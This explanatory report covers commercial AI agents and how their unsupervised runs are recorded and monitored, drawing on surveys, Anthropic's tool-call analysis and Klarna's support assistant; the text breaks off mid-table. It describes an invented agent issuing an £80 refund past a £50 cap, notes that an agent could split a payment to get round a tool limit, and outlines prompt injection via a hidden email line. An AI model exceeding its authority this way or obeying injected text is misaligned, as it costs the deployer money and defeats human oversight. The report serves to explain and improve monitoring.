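# Autonomous AI agents in commercial use and how their behaviour is monitored

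## What a commercial agent is and what it means to monitor one

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. The tools are ordinary software, such as an order database, a payment service, an email account or a trading app. Companies now use agents to answer customers, approach possible buyers, place trades and publish articles. A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the event that triggers it to the finish. A run is unsupervised when no person approves or watches the actions as they happen. People have to use records to find out what happened in an unsupervised run, and what those records can show depends on how agents work.

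### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and gives back text. It cannot look up an order or pay anyone. The program around it does that: it sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the requests it finds there. Engineers call this program the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and puts the same cycle at the heart of every agent:

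1. A person or an event supplies a goal. The harness puts it into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is one request to outside software, such as reading an order or issuing a refund.
4. If the model has asked for a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt.
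5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply arrives with no tool call in it.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its agent software. A programmer asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It requests the contents of two files, then edits one of them and runs the tests again. The tests pass, and the model reports this in a closing message. No one set this sequence in advance; each step depended on the result of the previous one.

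The loop ends when the model stops making tool calls, whether or not it has done the job properly. A company can also limit a run by capping the number of passes or the money spent. Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and that the main product is often what the agent changed along the way rather than its closing message. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when space runs short during a long run, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost as a result.

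Every action passes through the harness, so it is a natural place to record or refuse requests. Anthropic's software lets a company insert a check that runs before a tool call and can block it. If the check blocks a call, the model receives a notice of refusal and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

A plain chatbot converses but takes no actions, so if it gives a customer the wrong refund policy, harm follows only when somebody relies on the answer. Fixed automation does take actions, but a programmer chooses the steps in advance. For example, the software might always send small refunds straight to the payment service and large ones to a queue. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from such automation by whether the model directs its own steps or follows a script.

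Most agents inside companies combine fixed rules with some freedom to decide, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, included only those that met a set of criteria. Among other things, a product had to be able to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, and to change things as well as read them.

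### Five levels of autonomy

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They sort agents into five levels by the role the user still plays.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
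| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Direct every step |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the plan, take over any task |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts for long stretches, asking for advice and preferences | Comment, pause, ask for changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Approve, reject, supply a password |
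| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity logs, press an emergency off-switch |

Developers choose the level. They can keep a very capable model at L1 by making it ask before every action, or let a weak model that only does arithmetic run all day at L5. A shop could set up the same support agent at different levels. At L1, an employee writes to the customer and asks the agent to find the order. At L4, the agent handles the complaint and waits for consent only when the refund is large. At L5, it handles the complaint without asking, and the employee may read about it afterwards.

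L4 is less secure than it looks because reviewers can stop paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry that they will rubber-stamp whatever appears, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests. IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. If a reviewer approves every request within two seconds, the agent is operating at close to L5, even though it is still configured as L4.

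The scheme also fits customer service a little awkwardly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a shop, that would be the customer, who can neither see the logs nor switch the agent off. It makes more sense there to treat the staff of the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, as the user. Often no employee starts the run. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that people configure by hand and that then run at L3 to L5 whenever triggered, for example by a new email.

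### An £80 refund

In an invented example, a customer emails an online shop to say that a lamp arrived cracked. The email triggers a run, in which the shop's support agent makes four tool calls. It reads the order, which is for one lamp at £80. It reads the refund policy, which allows the agent to refund up to £50 and requires it to pass anything larger to a member of staff. It requests an £80 refund through the payment service, and the money goes out. It then emails the customer an apology and a confirmation, and the run ends.

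Ordinary software monitoring checks for failed requests, slow responses and server outages. None of these occurred here, and all four tool calls succeeded. Nothing in the payment service blocked the request, because the shop's credentials were valid and the £50 cap was written only in a document. In an example from Anthropic, by contrast, an agent files a hotel receipt and the company's expense system flags it for exceeding the nightly limit. That limit is built into the tool, so a breach produces an error that both the agent and the monitoring software can detect.

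In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and deliberately gave it the same weakness as the shop. Its refund tool pays out even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check, as a real payment interface would. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs and asked a fairly small language model to find them. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the customer's request and that reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check them, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. It still missed about four in five of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to the replies. Real agents make a different mix of mistakes, so the perfect score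 will not carry over to them, but the reason for the first failure will. The final reply may show no sign of a fault, just as a reader of the conversation about the lamp finds only a polite email and a customer with no complaint left.

In Mohammadi's terms, the £80 refund is a "loud" fault because the outcome differs from the one the policy requires. A correct refund issued without the required check would be a "silent" fault. The shop's staff won't notice even a loud fault unless somebody has arranged to compare the refund with the cap.

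A list of tool calls is not enough either, as Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion*. It shows which tools an agent used and with what inputs, but not whether the actions followed policy or whether the customer was told the truth. They re-examined runs that τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, had scored as successes, and found that 27% to 78% of them hid some violation. These figures are weak evidence of failure rates today, because they come from three 2025 models, one of which, GPT-5, judged all the runs, including its own, and because the benchmark itself had defects, which Cao and colleagues also found. The distinctions between kinds of violation will stay useful for longer. Paying £80 breaks the policy, while telling the customer that the shop always refunds in full would misstate it. An agent could also confirm a refund it never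 issued, or quote a price that does not match the order. To catch any of these, a checker needs the policy and the order data alongside the agent's actions and words.

### Four questions about any run

Four questions about the lamp also apply to any agent: whether anything recorded the run, whether anyone examined the record, how soon someone noticed the fault, and whether anyone could stop or undo the action.

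Parts of the shop's run left a record. The payment company stored a refund and the mail server stored an email. These are logs, or records of single events, and each is accurate and looks normal. The fault only appears when the policy the agent read is compared with the refund it issued a moment later. That comparison requires a trace, a record that links all the steps of one run in order, with their inputs, outputs and timing (engineers call each timed step a span). Fuller records let people reconstruct more of what the system did, a property engineers call observability.

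A stored trace is of no use until a monitor, meaning a person or program that looks for faults and raises alerts, examines it. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) treats recording, detection and human review as separate problems, each with its own costs. Its example is a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Keeping every model reply and tool call is expensive, automatic checking adds computing costs, and a person with the right expertise still has to decide whether a flagged case was a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one.

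IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells agent software, lets an agent resolve the company's own simplest IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Each action leaves a record of the reasoning behind it, and a reviewer audits a selection of these records biweekly. Because the reviewer examines only some of the stored records, a mistake in the rest may surface only if an employee complains. Dayos accepts this because it limits the arrangement to actions it can reverse.

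Timing matters because an agent can quickly repeat a mistake. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The shop could easily take longer to catch its agent's mistake, because a customer who has received a full refund has no reason to write in, and nobody would notice until someone checked the accounts. If the agent handles forty such complaints a day and exceeds its authority by £30 each time, it would pay out £36,000 without approval between monthly checks.

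The last question concerns oversight, the ability and authority to correct, stop or reverse what an agent does. The run is over in moments, so an off-switch would prevent the shop's next refund but not this one. IMDA counts payments and sent messages as irreversible actions and recommends that a human approve them first. It also prefers limits built into the tool to limits written into the agent's instructions. A payment tool that refused anything above £50 would have stopped the £80 refund, though an agent might have got around the limit by paying £50 and then £30. Srikumar and Nguyen argue more generally that constraints work against failures someone predicted, and that monitoring is for the failures no one did.

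Some failures have an outside cause, such as prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts on them against the wishes of the people it works for. If the customer's email had contained a hidden line telling the agent to ignore the cap, the agent would have made the same four tool calls with the same results, and only a record that included the email's full text would reveal the cause.

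The monitoring gap is the part of agents' behaviour that these four answers don't cover. A company that stores everything can still have a large gap if nobody reviews what it stores, or if somebody reviews it a month late, when payments can't be recovered.

### Who holds the record

Even the first question may have no single answer, because several organisations take part in one run. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the underlying model, so the text of every prompt and reply passes through its computers. The provider may keep none of that text. OpenAI, for example, offers business customers an arrangement called zero data retention, under which, Bolin writes, it stores a customer's decryption key but not the data. The platform, such as Salesforce or HubSpot, is the company whose product the deployer uses to build and run the agent, and it is usually best placed to hold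 a record of the sequence of steps. The owners of the tools, here a payment company and an email company, have records of the refund and the message but not of the reasons for them. The deployer wrote the policy and knows what should have happened, but may see only the parts of the run that the platform chooses to display.

One company can fill several of these roles, and a shop that built its own agent would hold more of the record itself. The trend towards ready-made connections has the opposite effect. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to outside software. Bolin notes that Codex does not extend its sandbox to tools reached through MCP, so the tools' owners have to supply the safeguards.

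Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party in such a chain bears clear responsibility. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, however many suppliers are involved. Both can be true, which leaves the shop accountable for a run that it may be unable to reconstruct. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history and, if a supplier has none, to look for another product or give the agent less to do. Without such logs, the shop would have to start from the payment company's statement, which would show £80, a date and an order number.

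## Why companies deploy agents and how far it has gone

Agents can handle routine work for less than an employee costs, work at night, and take on more cases at once than a team of people. A company may therefore want one even if it cannot fully reconstruct what the agent did. Executives and investors also press for agents, and platforms sell ready-made ones that a department can set up without engineers.

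### The cost of one complaint

Made-up prices for the invented online shop illustrate the saving. An employee costs the shop £18 an hour, including overheads, and spends ten minutes on each complaint, so each complaint costs £3. The agent's supplier charges £1 for each complaint the agent settles and nothing for those it passes to staff, which is called pay-per-resolution pricing. If the agent settles 60% of complaints, the average cost falls to £1.80, made up of 60p in fees and £1.20 in staff time. With forty complaints a day, the shop saves £48 a day.

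This leaves out mistakes and the cost of finding them. Two overpayments of £30 would more than cancel the day's saving. The shop could have an employee check each run, but staff time costs 30p a minute and the agent saves only £2 on each complaint it settles. A check of six minutes and forty seconds would use up the whole saving. Spending five minutes on one run in twenty would cost 7.5p per settled complaint but leave the other nineteen unchecked. At these prices, the agent pays for itself only if staff don't check most of its runs.

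Evidence of real savings is patchy. Salesforce, which sells agents, reports in the 2026 edition of *State of Service* that service leaders and operations staff who used agents had predicted the year before that costs would fall by 20% on average. For *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people how costs had changed over the past year. Among those whose employers used AI in service operations, about 38% reported lower costs there, and most of them put the drop at 10% or less. These answers cover every kind of AI, including plain chatbots. Only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed to their company's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

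The price of a single task is also only part of the total cost. In Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), based on the research firm's survey of technology executives, 58% of chief information officers reported growing pressure to save money through AI, but 51% expected AI to raise the total cost of their technology over its lifetime. The costs Gartner says they should count include platform fees, supervision and workforce changes, as well as the charge for running the model. Many companies can't yet calculate that total. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), only 26% of large US companies reported a full, real-time view of what their AI systems cost to operate.

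### Nights, peaks and backlogs

An agent can start a run whenever an email arrives, day or night. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million tool calls, found that the tasks agents performed most independently included watching email for urgent business messages and checking at intervals that computer systems were healthy. Such monitoring has to continue around the clock, though most of the time nothing happens. Customers also write whenever it suits them. Salesforce found that 83% of service organisations with agents used them on five or more channels, most commonly email, online chat, messaging apps, text messages and the phone.

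Some companies deploy agents because they have more work than their staff can handle. Asymbl, a workforce company featured in Salesforce's *New Study of 2,025 Agentic AI Leaders*, had more job candidates in 2025 than its recruiters could process. It built an agent that drafts job descriptions, screens candidates, schedules interviews and sends offers, and then hired 100 people in 100 days. Salesforce, whose software the agent runs on, presents this as a success, and 96% of the recruits stayed. These figures don't measure how many good candidates the agent screened out, and a rejected applicant would struggle to tell if it had made a mistake.

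An executive at Smarsh, a business with 22,000 users, told Salesforce that agents were "deflecting" nearly 68% of the calls coming into its support portal, meaning that those calls never reached an employee. That figure may include customers who gave up as well as those whose problems the agent solved.

### Pressure from above and products off the shelf

Many managers start from pressure from their executives rather than a calculation like the shop's. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, 91% reported such pressure to implement AI. In a later survey of 199 service leaders, Gartner (2026) found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while overall service budgets had grown by 2%, which means that much of the money must have come from other parts of the budget.

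Pressure from investors and boards does not always lead companies to deploy agents. KPMG surveyed 100 leaders of asset managers and private equity firms, and 87% said the need to demonstrate value to investors or the board influenced their AI strategy. Only 19% of these firms had deployed agents, while 52% were still running pilots. They may have good reasons to wait, since they are regulated and handle other people's money.

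Companies have less reason to wait now that ready-made platforms let an employee write an agent's instructions in ordinary language and connect it to the company's email or customer records. Salesforce found that, among businesses that used its agent platform consistently between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of agents switched on nearly tripled and the average time to create one fell by 53%. The analysis leaves out companies that tried agents and gave up.

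Easier set-up also shifts control away from central IT. Gartner found that other departments already develop about 15% of companies' technology, and 80% of technology executives expected AI to increase the number of such projects by 2030. However, 73% of companies had no plans for rules on who owns these systems and their costs. A sales team can therefore start an agent that the IT department will have to answer for, and IT may not know which customer records the agent can change.

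### What adoption surveys count

Salesforce surveyed 3,075 customer service professionals in 13 countries in March and April 2026, and 66% said their organisation used "agentic AI", up from 39% a year earlier. It defined the term as autonomous systems designed to take action and support more complex service workflows. The research firm Forrester reported in *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) that three-quarters of business leaders said they were adopting agentic AI, but it concluded that only a small minority had it in meaningful production beyond what it calls "agentish" chatbots.

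Most of this gap probably comes from what each firm counted. A service employee can truthfully answer yes to Salesforce if one agent sorts incoming emails or the company's chatbot can look up an order. Forrester spoke to the architects who build these systems and applied a stricter standard. Both firms also have a commercial interest in the subject, since Salesforce sells agents and Forrester sells advice to companies that feel they are falling behind.

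A later Salesforce survey supports Forrester. In May 2026, Salesforce surveyed 2,025 people who influence their companies' purchases of agents, and whose companies are therefore probably further along than average with agents. Only 30% worked for companies that had fully deployed agents, while 47% were at the pilot stage and 23% were still evaluating them. Some of the rise from 39% to 66% may also reflect a different mix of respondents, since the earlier figure came from the seventh edition of Salesforce's *State of Service*, which surveyed 6,500 people in 40 countries.

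Tinkoff and colleagues used a stricter definition. An agent had to act in the real world and be able to plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. They also asked whether companies were scaling agents, meaning they had moved past experiments and pilots. The share of large companies doing so rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. The numbers were much lower in any single department. IT was highest, at 12% of respondents, and service operations reached no more than 10%, far below Salesforce's 66%.

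Surveys by companies that sell software to engineers differ even more. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, found in its *State of Agent Engineering* that 57.3% of respondents had agents in production. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that 95 of 1,837 respondents did, or about 5%. People who answer a survey about agent engineering are unusually likely to have built an agent, so LangChain's figure is a poor guide to businesses in general.

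Official surveys have far larger samples but cover AI of any kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey to estimate that about 18% of businesses were using AI in April 2026. If that estimate is right, the share using agents must be lower. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey's detailed questions on AI, a response rate of around 10%. Two-thirds of the businesses using AI said it only helped people with tasks and had neither replaced any tasks nor created new ones.

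| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, spring 2026 | 3,075 service professionals | Any use of agentic AI in customer service | 66% |
| Salesforce, May 2026 | 2,025 people who influence purchases of agents | Full deployment | 30% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels | Agents past the pilot stage in at least one department | 40% of large companies, 22% of smaller ones |
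| KPMG | 204 leaders of US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Deployment of agents | 53% |
| Gartner | Technology executives | Deployment of agents | 37%, with 34% more planning it within a year |
| LangChain | Agent builders | Agents in production | 57% |
| Cleanlab, 2025 | 1,837 engineering and AI leaders | Agents live in production | 5% |
| Bonney and colleagues | US businesses of all sizes | Any use of AI | 18% |

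Company size explains part of this spread. In the Census figure, a two-person café counts as much as a bank. The US Federal Reserve (2026) compared that figure with the 78% found for AI of any kind in a survey that weights companies by number of employees. Large companies serve so many people that a customer is much more likely to meet an agent than the share of businesses using one would suggest.

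### How much companies let agents do alone

The fact that a company has an agent doesn't show whether anyone supervises it. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey that the consultancy Avanade commissioned of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. For chatbots and virtual agents, 59% said their systems could act within set rules without routine review or could finish whole processes without human approval. But 56% said the same of robotic process automation, which follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, so the answers evidently cover a good deal of ordinary automation.

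Survey figures are lower for agents that work more independently. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) found that 75% of 360 IT leaders had piloted or deployed some form of agent or were doing so, but only 15% were even considering agents that need no human oversight. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of those with deployed agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a person intervened. Models have improved considerably since, so companies may have relaxed these limits.

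Not all of the more recent evidence points towards greater freedom. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked respondents at companies with autonomous agents whether they let agents make certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. The share who said yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The drop may partly reflect who happened to answer, but it does not support the idea that human approval is steadily disappearing.

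Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, reported a survey of 260 engineers, architects and managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. In it, 64% said their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support them. Among software developers and engineers the figure was 75%. Seven in ten of the engineers and architects who had rushed expected to rebuild much of what they had shipped, and 36% could not switch off or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies appear to lack it, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate how unprepared their employers were.

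In Salesforce's May survey, companies with lighter oversight of their agents reported a positive return after 7.2 months on average, against 9.3 months for those with heavier oversight. But 32% of companies with below-average oversight had discovered an agent acting outside its limits only after a serious error, compared with 18% of those with above-average oversight. Some of the difference in timing may arise because companies with simple, low-risk tasks need fewer controls and also see results sooner. Even so, a manager who must show a return within the year has an incentive to add the controls later.

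### A census of agents' tools

Survey answers depend on what each respondent calls an agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) instead counted the tools available to agents. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where Stein works, carried out the project with the Bank of England. The count covered public MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer agents one or more tools. A calendar server, for example, might have one tool for reading appointments and another for adding them.

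Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, entries with no GitHub stars and pages that were not servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model then sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. To check the model's labels, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly download counts, which existed for 3,854 of the servers.

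Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads. Among tools published by registered companies, their share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%. Action tools still made up only 36% of the tools available, so the growth came from the popularity of certain ones, mainly those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

Such general-purpose tools are harder to supervise than specialised ones. A tool that only issues refunds has an obvious purpose, and a company can block or cap it. A browser tool can do almost anything a person can do on a website. If the shop's agent had made its £80 refund by clicking through the payment company's site, the record of its tool calls would list only pages and clicks, and a reviewer would have to work out from them that the agent had paid someone.

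The census also found that the number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 by February 2026. Stein highlights a trend towards cryptocurrency tools, which worry financial regulators because such transfers are harder to reverse and less regulated. The count doesn't measure how much money agents have moved.

The census's figures for "use" also need careful reading. A download shows only that someone installed a server, but Stein counts it as one use of every tool on that server. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine may download the same server again, while a company that connects to a server hosted elsewhere may download nothing. The census also leaves out private tools. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

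Tools for software and IT made up 67% of the tools in the data, and servers devoted mainly to them drew 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of tools, and servers in those fields for 5% of downloads. Programmers are also using agents to build new servers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026, so a shortage of engineers increasingly matters less to what agents can connect to.

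### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

A model provider can observe the tool calls agents actually make, which download counts don't show. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Its researchers used Claude to assess each call, along with the instructions and conversation before it, for what the agent was doing, how risky the action was and whether a person was involved.

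Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up a few per cent at most. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's message can look like human direction even if the agent is only sorting it. Anthropic therefore treats 73% as an upper bound, so at least 27% of calls had no visible human involvement. A person may still have reviewed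 some of those agents' work later, outside the text Claude could read.

The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so it doesn't show how many jobs end in something irreversible. Most tool calls in a long programming run read or edit files, and a run with 200 such calls counts 200 times as much in the sample as a run with one. In the run that refunded the lamp, two of the four tool calls, the payment and the email to the customer, were hard to take back. An agent that reads 99 documents and then sends one disastrous email has a rate of irreversible calls of only 1%.

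People were also less involved in harder work. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Anthropic suggests that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring harder tasks.

Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. If a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user, new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about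 9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that users stop checking every step in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. From these findings, the company argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, but should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the fact that some reviewers approve requests without reading them supports it.

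The finding may not carry over to commercial agents. A programmer using Claude Code can watch it work, run the resulting code and stop the agent in the middle of a task, but nobody is watching a support agent as it answers a customer at night. If a company stops requiring approval for that agent's actions, it won't necessarily have someone watching them closely instead.

Agents were also working longer without a break, but only in their longest turns. The typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more independence than people gave them.

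These data end in early 2026, and use has grown since. A later Anthropic analysis, again of programmers, covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that average use was 20 hours a week and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of programming agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Why a provider cannot join requests into a run

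Anthropic could measure turns and interruptions only in Claude Code. It says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests from other companies' agents into one session, even though every request passes through its computers.

This is because each pass through the agent loop reaches the provider as a separate request, and only the harness definitely records which requests belong to the same run. Each prompt normally contains the earlier conversation, so a provider could try to match prompts that begin with the same text. That would work for a simple agent, but it would fail when the harness replaced old material with a summary or gave part of the job to a second agent with its own instructions. Some steps might also go to another provider's model, and thousands of runs by the same deployer may begin with identical instructions.

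A single request shows the provider what happened before a tool call but not what happened after it. If Claude asks for an £80 refund, its reply contains only the tool call. The provider can see whether the payment service accepted it only in the next prompt, if there is one. Even a reported success might come from a test system that moves no real money.

Trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous groups of tasks in Anthropic's sample. Claude scored it 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not determine whether any of the trades took place.

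## Customer service: Klarna's support assistant

Klarna, a Swedish bank, lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, so its customers often have questions about refunds, returns and payment dates. In early 2024 it launched an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's models, to answer them. Klarna has said more publicly about the assistant's results than most companies have about theirs, including that quality suffered.

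### The 2024 launch

FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprinted the results Klarna published after the assistant's first month of live use. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time support workers. Customers rated it about as highly as they rated people and finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million gain from the assistant. OpenAI published the same claims on its own site and listed managing refunds and returns among the assistant's tasks. Managing refunds could mean paying them or only explaining how to get them, so it is unclear how much the assistant did beyond talking.

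Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained two of the figures in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. The 700 worked for the outside suppliers that provide Klarna's human support, not for Klarna itself. Klarna had needed about 3,000 of the suppliers' workers on average and now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million was a forecast of how much less Klarna would pay the suppliers that year than it had budgeted, and outsiders can't check that internal budget.

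The number of conversations an assistant handles is a poor measure of how much human work it replaces. At 11 minutes each, the 2.3 million conversations would have taken support workers about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 2,600 people, well above the figure of 700. The gap may exist because support workers often handle several chats at once, and the 11 minutes probably included waiting time between replies. Some customers may also have asked the assistant things they would never have queued to ask a person.

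Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the key measure was whether the assistant made fewer and less severe mistakes than people did, and that Klarna monitored this very closely. He gave no error rates, and the launch figures didn't include any.

### The return to hiring people

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising its support, which had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. His remark did not make clear how far quality had fallen, or whether the cause was the assistant itself or excessive cuts to human support. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* went further than Klarna, reporting customer dissatisfaction after the move to the chatbot.

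Klarna continued to expand the assistant. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of 853 full-time support workers and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. CX Dive also wrote that Klarna laid off workers when it introduced the assistant, but Siemiatkowski had told CBS News that the layoffs took place in 2022 and affected no support workers, and that Klarna had since shrunk by not replacing people who left. Neither account shows what happened to the suppliers' workers.

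Klarna's prospectus for its stock market listing provides a partial independent check on the savings. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, pointed out that customer service and operations costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant's launch, and by only $37 million in 2024, after it. The newsletter inferred that AI may have contributed less than Klarna suggested. This is a fair challenge but not a decisive one, because Klarna's support workers already had an AI helper before the launch, so AI may have accounted for part of the 2023 fall too. The 2024 fall does little to confirm the $40 million forecast, although the figures are close, because the forecast compared spending with a budget rather than with the previous year.

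Klarna's headcount is a worse guide because it never included the support workers whose work the assistant took over. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported that staff numbers had dropped from 5,000 to 3,800, and Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* gives an average of 3,027 for 2025.

The annual report, which Klarna's board signed in February 2026, describes customer service provided by both the assistant and human agents, who still come from suppliers. The assistant works around the clock in more than 25 markets, and a customer it can't help can ask for a person or request a callback. Klarna reviews key measures with the suppliers' managers and team leaders every week and visits the suppliers' sites at least once a year. After phone calls and chats, it asks customers whether the contact resolved their problem and, separately, how satisfied they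 were. It also records every complaint, classifies the cause and compiles monthly reports on trends. When Klarna finds that it has made a mistake, it can pay a refund or write off a debt.

The public admission came about fifteen months after the launch figures. If Klarna held the same weekly reviews during that time, its managers may have noticed the problem much earlier. But complaint records leave out customers who give up without complaining, and those customers may not answer surveys either.

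### What support teams measure

Klarna's launch figures covered handling time, repeat contacts and customer satisfaction, which are common measures of support. Companies that use agents usually add the resolution rate, the share of conversations counted as settled without a human employee.

A fall in handling time from 11 minutes to two may mean that customers get answers faster, but customers who give up after ninety seconds also lower the average. Comparisons with human support workers can also mislead, because if an AI agent takes all the simple questions, the workers are left with the difficult ones and their average time rises even though they work as fast as before.

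Repeat contacts are a better test because customers with unsolved problems often write again, so the 25% drop in them is the most persuasive of Klarna's launch figures. But the assistant had been live for only a month, and a customer whose refund was due in six weeks had no reason yet to complain. The count also depends on whether Klarna links a failed chat to the same customer's phone call the next day.

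Satisfaction scores come only from customers who complete the survey, usually before they can tell whether the agent's answer was right. The customer who received the unauthorised £80 refund for a lamp would probably have given the agent the highest score. Another customer might give an agent a low score for correctly refusing a refund. Klarna separately asks whether the contact resolved the problem, which helps with the second case but not the first.

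The resolution rate depends on what the platform counts as resolved. Zendesk, a large support platform, explains in its help article *About automated resolutions for AI agents* that when an agent suggests articles, a customer's click on an article preview can count as a resolution, unless the customer then asks for a live chat or says the problem remains. A customer may click on an article that looks useful and find nothing in it that helps.

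### One hundred conversations

Suppose the invented online shop's agent handles 100 conversations in a day. In 30 of them, the customer asks for a member of staff or says the answer didn't help. The platform counts the other 70 as resolved and reports a resolution rate of 70%. But the agent solved the problem in only 55 of those 70. Nine customers gave up, and six accepted the agent's wrong answer that they had 60 days to return an item, when the shop's policy allows 30.

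| What happened | Conversations | Platform's count | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 55 | Resolved | The order system shows the right refund, replacement or change |
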